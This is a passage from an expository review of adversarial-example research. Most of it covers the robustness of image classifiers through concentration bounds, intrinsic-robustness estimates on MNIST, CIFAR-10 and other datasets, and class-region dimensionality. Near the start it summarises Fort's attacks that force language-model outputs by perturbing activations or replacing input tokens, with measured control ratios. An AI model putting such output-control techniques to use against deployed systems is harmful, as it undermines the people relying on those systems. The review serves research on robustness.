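| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27 | 28 |

Fort emphasised that the last column varies little compared with model size. Within the Pythia family, the attacker needs 15 to 24 activations per output token. But D isn't the only influence on how much control the attacker has, because Phi-1 has as many activations per token as Pythia-1.4B and gives the attacker only a third as much control.

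Halving the number of values the attacker controls halves the effect, as in the image experiments with an ℓ∞ limit. But Fort did not limit the size of the perturbation, so his formula contains no ε and doesn't test ε(d/n)^(1/q). Without a limit, an attacker can flip a linear classifier's answer by changing any single input with a nonzero weight. The number of dimensions matters in Fort's experiments because the attacker has to get many output tokens right at once, much as solving more equations requires more unknowns. His results therefore show how much output an attacker can control, but not how small a perturbation can be.

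Fort argues that attacks are easy when the attacker controls many more dimensions than the output has. He checked this with a different attack on Pythia-70M, which replaced whole tokens instead of adjusting activations. A choice among about 50,000 tokens carries roughly 16 bits, while 512 activations of 16 bits each carry 8,192 bits, so replacing a token should give about 0.002 times as much control. It took about 8 replaced tokens to force one output token, which gives a measured ratio of 0.005. This attack searched through the possible tokens one by one and used no gradients or small steps, so the linear explanation doesn't account for the rough agreement between the predicted and measured ratios.

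## 2019 to 2026: measurements on real images

The concentration theorems apply only if inputs are spread evenly enough. In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues could only guess how evenly photographs fill the cube of possible images. Starting in 2019, other researchers tested the assumption on collections of real images.

### Searching for isolated errors

If a distribution is concentrated, almost all inputs are close to every set that holds a few percent of them. Finding one set of that size that is far from most images is therefore enough to show that a dataset is not concentrated. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this into a method for estimating what they call intrinsic robustness, the best robustness that any classifier with a given error rate could have.

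Suppose a set holds 5% of all images, and only 6% of images, including those in the set, lie within ε of it. A classifier that gives the wrong label inside this set and the right one everywhere else has an error rate of 5%, and an attacker with budget ε can raise it only to 6%. In this case, concentration doesn't rule out a robust classifier, although there may be no training method that can produce it.

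Researchers have only a sample of images, and a sufficiently flexible search could always find a set that looks isolated in the sample but isn't in the full distribution. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore limited their search to simple shapes. For ℓ∞ budgets, each candidate set was everything outside T boxes, and for ℓ2 budgets, it was a union of T balls. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value if T and the number of images grow together at suitable rates. The proof assumes that the search finds the best set of each kind, but their search doesn't guarantee this.

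In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) replaced the boxes and balls with half-spaces. The distance from an image to a half-space is the clean score divided by the dual norm of the weights, so they measured concentration with the central formula of the linear explanation. A half-space is far from most images if its weights have a small dual norm and the images vary a lot in the direction of the weights. To find such weights, Prescott and colleagues computed the directions in which the images vary most, and tried raising each direction's entries to different powers.

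They chose half-spaces because of an isoperimetric theorem, which they proved for normally distributed inputs with covariance matrix Σ and any ℓp budget with p of at least 2. If a set has probability α, the inputs within ε of it have a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ)

where ‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ is the largest factor by which the square root of Σ can stretch a vector's ℓp norm. For ℓ2, this factor is the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variance, and a half-space facing that direction reaches the bound. For independent inputs with the same standard deviation σ, the factor is σ for every p. If p is greater than 2, a half-space that depends on a single coordinate then reaches the bound.

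For artificial inputs with 784 independent normal values each, the exact answer is known. With α = 5% and an ℓ∞ budget of one standard deviation, the theorem gives 25.95%. On 30,000 such inputs, the half-space search found 26.4%. The earlier search with boxes found 89.8%, which made the distribution look much more concentrated than it is.

The next table shows results for real images. Each set contains about 1% of the MNIST digits or 5% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, which are roughly the error rates of good classifiers. The last two columns give the share of test images within ε of the best set found.

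| Images | ℓ∞ budget | Boxes (2019) | Half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

For CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, concentration therefore allows a classifier to be right on 93.7% of images under attack. Trained networks score well below this. Among the networks tested at this size in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), an ordinary network with an error rate of 5.2% on clean images scores 0% under attack, and three networks with defences score 43.2%, 60.0% and 71.1%. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network of 2014 misclassified 17.9% of digits after a single gradient step of 0.25, while the minimum error rate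 implied by concentration is less than 2%.

Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration can't be the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. Prescott and colleagues found lower figures and went further, saying that concentration is not an important factor for these datasets. Both conclusions are about the vulnerability that concentration makes unavoidable for any classifier. The sets they found don't have to resemble real classifiers' errors, so *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds a minimum level of label uncertainty for the set.

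### What the ℓ∞ figures can't show

Data as concentrated as the theory requires can also give low percentages, so these results don't show that photographs are unusually unconcentrated. Suppose that CIFAR-10 images consisted of 3,072 independent, normally distributed values with σ = 0.25. For α = 5% and ε = 8/255, the theorem of Prescott and colleagues would give a minimum of only 6.4%, almost the same as the measured 6.3%. An error set that depends on just one of the values reaches this minimum, because an ℓ∞ attacker can change that value by only an eighth of a standard deviation.

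If the weights of the half-space instead point in a random direction, the same budget is enough to move more than 99.9% of these artificial inputs into the half-space. As in the half-space calculation, the difference comes entirely from how widely the classifier spreads its weights, so the linear sum can explain the gap between the ℓ∞ limit and the robustness of trained networks.

ℓ2 distances are more informative about the data. In their 2018 paper, Gilmer and colleagues had found a half-space that holds 1% of MNIST digits and has an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from all the digits. If the 784 pixels were independent and normally distributed with σ = 0.3, no set of that size could be more than about 0.7 away on average. MNIST is therefore much less concentrated in ℓ2 than independent pixels would be. Mahloujifar and colleagues also measured ℓ2 concentration, and across both norms they found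 a large gap between the limit and the best trained models in most settings.

### When adversarial examples are avoidable

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, gave a necessary condition and a separate sufficient condition on the data for a robust classifier to exist. They call a class concentrated if it lies in a tiny part of the input space, which is nearly the opposite of concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this property "localized" to avoid confusion.

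In the necessary condition, the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. Suppose that a classifier withstands every ℓ2 perturbation of length ε on all but a share δ of inputs. Then for at least one class, a share 1 − δ of the inputs lies in a set whose volume is at most

C e^(−nε)

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. The reason is that an input is safe only if it lies at least ε inside the region. Peeling a layer of thickness ε off any region in the ball leaves at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume, by a result called the Brunn–Minkowski theorem. For ε = 0.01, that is 97% in three dimensions but only 2 parts in 10⁴⁴ at n = 10,000.

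This condition is easy to meet. Pal and colleagues assume that no perturbation takes an input out of the ball, so every input is at least ε from the ball's surface. All the data then lie in a smaller ball of radius 1 − ε, which already has an exponentially small share of the original ball's volume. Finding that a class is localized therefore removes an obstacle to robustness but is weak evidence that a robust classifier exists.

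Localized classes may also overlap, and if two classes fill the same tiny set, no classifier can tell them apart. The sufficient condition therefore requires separation. Each class must have a set that contains all but a share δ of its inputs, and at most a share γ of its inputs may lie within 2ε of another class's set. A classifier can then give each set's label to every point within ε of that set, choosing one label where these regions overlap. An attacker can make this classifier err on at most a share δ + γ of inputs.

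Pal and colleagues illustrate this with two classes on a sphere. The first lies in a small cap around a point P, with angles from P distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.1 radians. The second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. An attacker who can turn an input by 0.01 radians can move only the outermost tenth of the first class across the flat boundary at the cap's edge. In high dimension, almost all of the second class lies near the equator, far from that boundary. The attacker therefore succeeds on about 5% of inputs if the classes are equally common.

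A sphere version of the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not apply to this example, because the density of the first class is infinite at P. The example also has a robust linear classifier for every n. Most of one class lies away from the boundary because of the same fact about the equator that puts errors close to most inputs in the sphere theorem.

These results establish that a robust classifier exists but don't show how to train one. Pal and colleagues did construct a classifier with provable guarantees for data close to a few low-dimensional subspaces. On MNIST, it resisted some perturbations that fell outside the guarantees of randomized smoothing, a standard method that averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of the input.

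### Localized classes of photographs

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the localization of photographs and the effect of n on three sets of high-resolution images. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to identify which of ten generators made each one. The team shrank all the images to several sizes to get the same pictures at different n.

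To measure localization, they drew the smallest box around all images of a class, with its sides along the directions in which the class varies. They then computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n

so that e^(−λ) is the typical (geometric mean) length of a side. The whole cube of possible images has λ = 0. A box has no volume unless the class contains more images than there are dimensions, so the team generated at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. This was feasible only up to 96 × 96 pixels, where n = 27,648.

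| Images | Average class, 32 × 32 | Average class, 96 × 96 | Whole dataset, 32 × 32 | Whole dataset, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

For VegSeed, the typical side of the box shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05. The volume would shrink exponentially with n even if λ stayed constant, and a rising λ makes it shrink even faster.

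Part of the rise comes from the method. When a class has barely more images than dimensions, the sample seems to vary less in some directions than the full distribution does. For independent, normally distributed data, this effect would add about 0.4 to λ at 96 × 96 and almost nothing at 32 × 32. This amount is much smaller than the measured increases, but the altered copies of one photograph are not independent, so the true bias may be larger.

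Most of the localization is also common to all images in a dataset. Neighbouring pixels in any photograph are similar, which confines all the classes to roughly the same small part of the cube. The average Food-30 class has a λ of 2.27 at 96 × 96, while the whole dataset has a λ of 1.86. The table is therefore weak evidence of whether the classes are far enough apart to meet Pal and colleagues' sufficient condition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider that condition generally too hard to check for real images.

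The figures are still large enough to make the cube theorem useless for these photographs. With the density bound U_c at its smallest possible value, 1 divided by the volume of the box, and γ for the mean squared error (MSE) that the attacker may cause, the theorem guarantees a success rate of at least

1 − e^(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ))

This is above zero only if γ is greater than about λ/π. For the average VegSeed class at 32 × 32, that threshold is an MSE of 0.25, which is enough to turn any picture into a plain grey square. Real attacks on these datasets typically need an MSE between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

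### The same photographs at four resolutions

The attacked images measured 64, 128, 256 or 400 pixels on each side, so n ranged from 12,288 to 480,000. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used four architectures: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet50 and a classifier built on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. They trained each in four ways: without a defence, with JPEG compression of the input, with a denoising step, and with adversarial training. With three datasets and four resolutions, this gave 192 networks, each given images of only one resolution.

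They attacked every correctly classified test image with small gradient steps until the label changed, and recorded the MSE. They measured a network's robustness by the MSE needed to fool it on 90% of these images. At higher resolution, the networks were generally more accurate on clean images but easier to attack. As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels, the MSE needed to fool the most robust network fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, about 15 on VegSeed and over 20 on ResynthDB.

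Interpreting these factors requires knowing the effect of a larger n alone. From 64 to 400 pixels per side, n grows 39-fold. If the ℓ2 distance to the nearest error stayed the same, as predicted both for a half-space of errors among independent pixels and for a network with random weights, the MSE would fall by a factor of 39. If the additional pixels were copies of existing ones and the classifier weighted them equally, the MSE would stay the same and the ℓ2 distance would grow by a factor of √39, or about 6.25.

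An MSE of γ corresponds to an ℓ2 length of √(nγ). The table below converts the results for the most robust network at each resolution to ℓ2 lengths.

| Images | MSE at 64 | MSE at 400 | ℓ2 at 64 | ℓ2 at 128 | ℓ2 at 256 | ℓ2 at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

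In all three cases, the ℓ2 distance to an error therefore grew as image width increased from 64 to 400 pixels. Larger images are easier to attack in the sense that the average change per pixel is smaller. The results lie between the two predictions, as expected if the additional pixels are partly new information and partly near-copies of their neighbours. In the earlier model with g independent pixels, the MSE at a fixed error rate is proportional to 1/g, so the Food-30 result would mean that g grew about sixfold while n grew 39-fold.

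Comparing the best network at each size mixes different architectures, so it helps to follow individual ones as well.

| Images | Network | Defence | MSE falls by a factor of | ℓ2 at 64 | ℓ2 at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30 | MobileNet | None | 28 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Food-30 | ResNet50 | None | 8 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Food-30 | ResNet50 | Adversarial training | 6 | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| ResynthDB | EfficientNet | None | 8 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
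| ResynthDB | ResNet50 | None | 132 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| ResynthDB | ResNet50 | Adversarial training | 235 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| ResynthDB | MobileNet | Adversarial training | 342 | 0.93 | 0.32 |

On Food-30, the distance grew for MobileNet, ResNet50 and EfficientNet under all four training methods. On ResynthDB, it grew for EfficientNet and fell for ResNet50 under all four methods. MobileNet's distance there stayed the same under JPEG compression and fell under the other three.

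Where the distance falls, the MSE has dropped by more than 39 times, and neither explanation predicts so large a drop from the number of inputs alone. The task may account for the rest of the drop. An image generator may leave faint traces in fine detail, which shrinking the image to 64 × 64 removes. A network given the full 400 × 400 image could learn to rely on these traces, which an attacker can change with a very small perturbation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues likewise suggest that dimension has a stronger effect when classification depends on weaker cues.

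The results for the CLIP classifiers are another reason not to attribute the whole fall to n. The team resized every image to 224 × 224 for these classifiers, so the networks had 150,528 inputs at every original resolution. Without a defence, the required MSE still fell by a factor of 6.5 on Food-30 and 26 on ResynthDB. The most robust network on ResynthDB at 400 pixels was also a CLIP classifier. Without the CLIP classifiers, the best ℓ2 distance on ResynthDB at 400 pixels is 0.85, slightly less than at 64 pixels.

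The adversarial training may also have been weaker at higher resolutions. It used at most 200 attack steps of size 0.01. If that size is an ℓ2 length, as is usual for this kind of attack, no training perturbation was longer than 2 at any resolution. Spread over all the pixels, a perturbation of that length is about six times fainter in an image 400 pixels wide than in one 64 pixels wide. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments with enlarged digits, adversarially trained networks kept the same robustness per pixel.

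### Forcing a particular wrong answer

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the network to give one particular wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case. If every label covers at least a share V of the cube, the attacker needs an ℓ2 budget only about √(ln(1/V)/π) larger than in an untargeted attack. For 30 labels of equal volume, this increase is 1.04 for any n. If the untargeted MSE is held fixed, the ratio of the targeted MSE to the untargeted MSE therefore tends to 1 as n grows.

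The measured ratio, averaged over the target classes, fell from 3.8 to 2.3 on VegSeed and from 3.6 to 2.6 on Food-30 between 64 and 400 pixels, but rose from 3.5 to 3.9 on ResynthDB. The difference between the two MSEs shrank on all three datasets, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took as support for the theorem. But n also grows, so the difference can shrink even when the extra length grows. On Food-30, the extra ℓ2 length rose from 1.7 to 3.2, which is three times the theoretical figure at the highest resolution. The targeted theorem requires the same density bound as the original, so it gives no guarantee for these images either. In the experiments, an attacker who chose which wrong answer the classifier gave needed a perturbation less than twice as long, on average, as one who accepted any wrong answer.

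### Volume in the network's class regions

Salvatore and colleagues look for the excess volume in the network instead of the data. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above a threshold, usually 0.9. For the class "cat", the set includes photographs of cats but also any noise pattern that the network confidently classifies as a cat. They hypothesize that these sets fill so much of the input space that every image lies close to the set of every other class.

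To sample the set for one class, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient of the class probability until it passes the threshold. They then measure how many directions the samples extend in, using the participation ratio

(v₁ + … + vₙ)² / (v₁² + … + vₙ²)

where v₁ to vₙ are the variances along the principal directions of the samples. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

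| Network | n | Network's class region | Natural images of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, images of 32 × 32 | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
| CLIP, images of 224 × 224 | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

CLIP measures how well an image fits a text, so each of its regions is defined by a caption, such as "a photo of a bedroom", and a threshold on similarity instead of probability. The region for a caption of random letters was just as large. A second estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 dimensions for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural images.

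In a simple model, a class region is an ellipsoid that extends in d of the n dimensions. A random point in the cube differs from it in the other n − d directions, so the average squared distance between them is at least about (n − d)/6. For n = 3,072, that is about 500 when d is 20. In a simulation with d = 3,072, the squared distance was only about 50. The average squared distance between two random points in the cube is 512.

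Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with accuracies under attack from 0% to over 70%. More robust networks had class regions with lower participation ratios, down to about 250. The regions were also farther from random noise images, with squared distances rising from almost 0 to about 600. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend. In the CIFAR-10 network with 71.1% accuracy under attack, the participation ratios for horses, dogs and deer were 140, 133 and 80, and the sampled images had begun to look like these animals. Samples from almost all other regions looked like noise.

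The two measurements are not independent. If a network is easy to fool, the search ends close to its starting noise image, so the samples are still almost pure noise. One million images of uniform noise, the number of samples Salvatore and colleagues used, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, which is close to the ordinary network's 3,060. A high ratio may therefore be largely another sign that the region was close to the starting image, rather than a separate cause of that closeness.

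The ratio also doesn't determine how robust a network is. In the network with 43.2% accuracy under attack, the ratios for the class regions ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, so some were almost as high as in the network that fails on every image. Nor is the ratio strictly a dimension. Any small enough change to an input leaves its probability above the threshold, so the region extends in all n directions for every network, but much farther in some directions than in others.

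In an appendix comparing their account with earlier ones, Salvatore and colleagues argue that the linear explanation does not easily explain why multi-step attacks succeed more often than single-step attacks. This is evidence against exact linearity, but a single step fooled most of the networks tested in 2014, so the linear part of a network's response is often enough to fool it. They agree with the concentration explanation that high dimension causes adversarial examples, but say that earlier work looked at the dimension of the input space or of the data. The input dimension is fixed and the data dimension is low, whereas training can change the size of a network's class regions.

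Salvatore and colleagues object to the account based on fragile features, pointing out that robust networks compress their whole class regions and don't merely ignore certain features. They also cite a 2019 paper by Stutz, Hein and Schiele that found adversarial examples among natural-looking inputs too, which is evidence against the theory that networks fail only on inputs unlike any natural image because training never covers them. Salvatore and colleagues consider their own account compatible with the finding that robust classifiers need more training data, since more data could help a network fit its regions to the real classes.

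Salvatore and colleagues also claim that a network can't be robust unless its class regions have as few dimensions as the natural classes. Tanay and Griffin's classifier for black and white half-images is a counterexample. Its region for "white" fills nearly half of the cube, so the region's participation ratio is almost n and nearly half of all noise images lie inside it. But an attacker has to change every pixel on the right of a real image by 0.5 to reach the boundary. The distance from noise images to a class region can therefore be a poor guide to the distance from real images to that region. Salvatore and colleagues checked this for the "truck" class and found that the two distances rose and fell together in the networks they studied.
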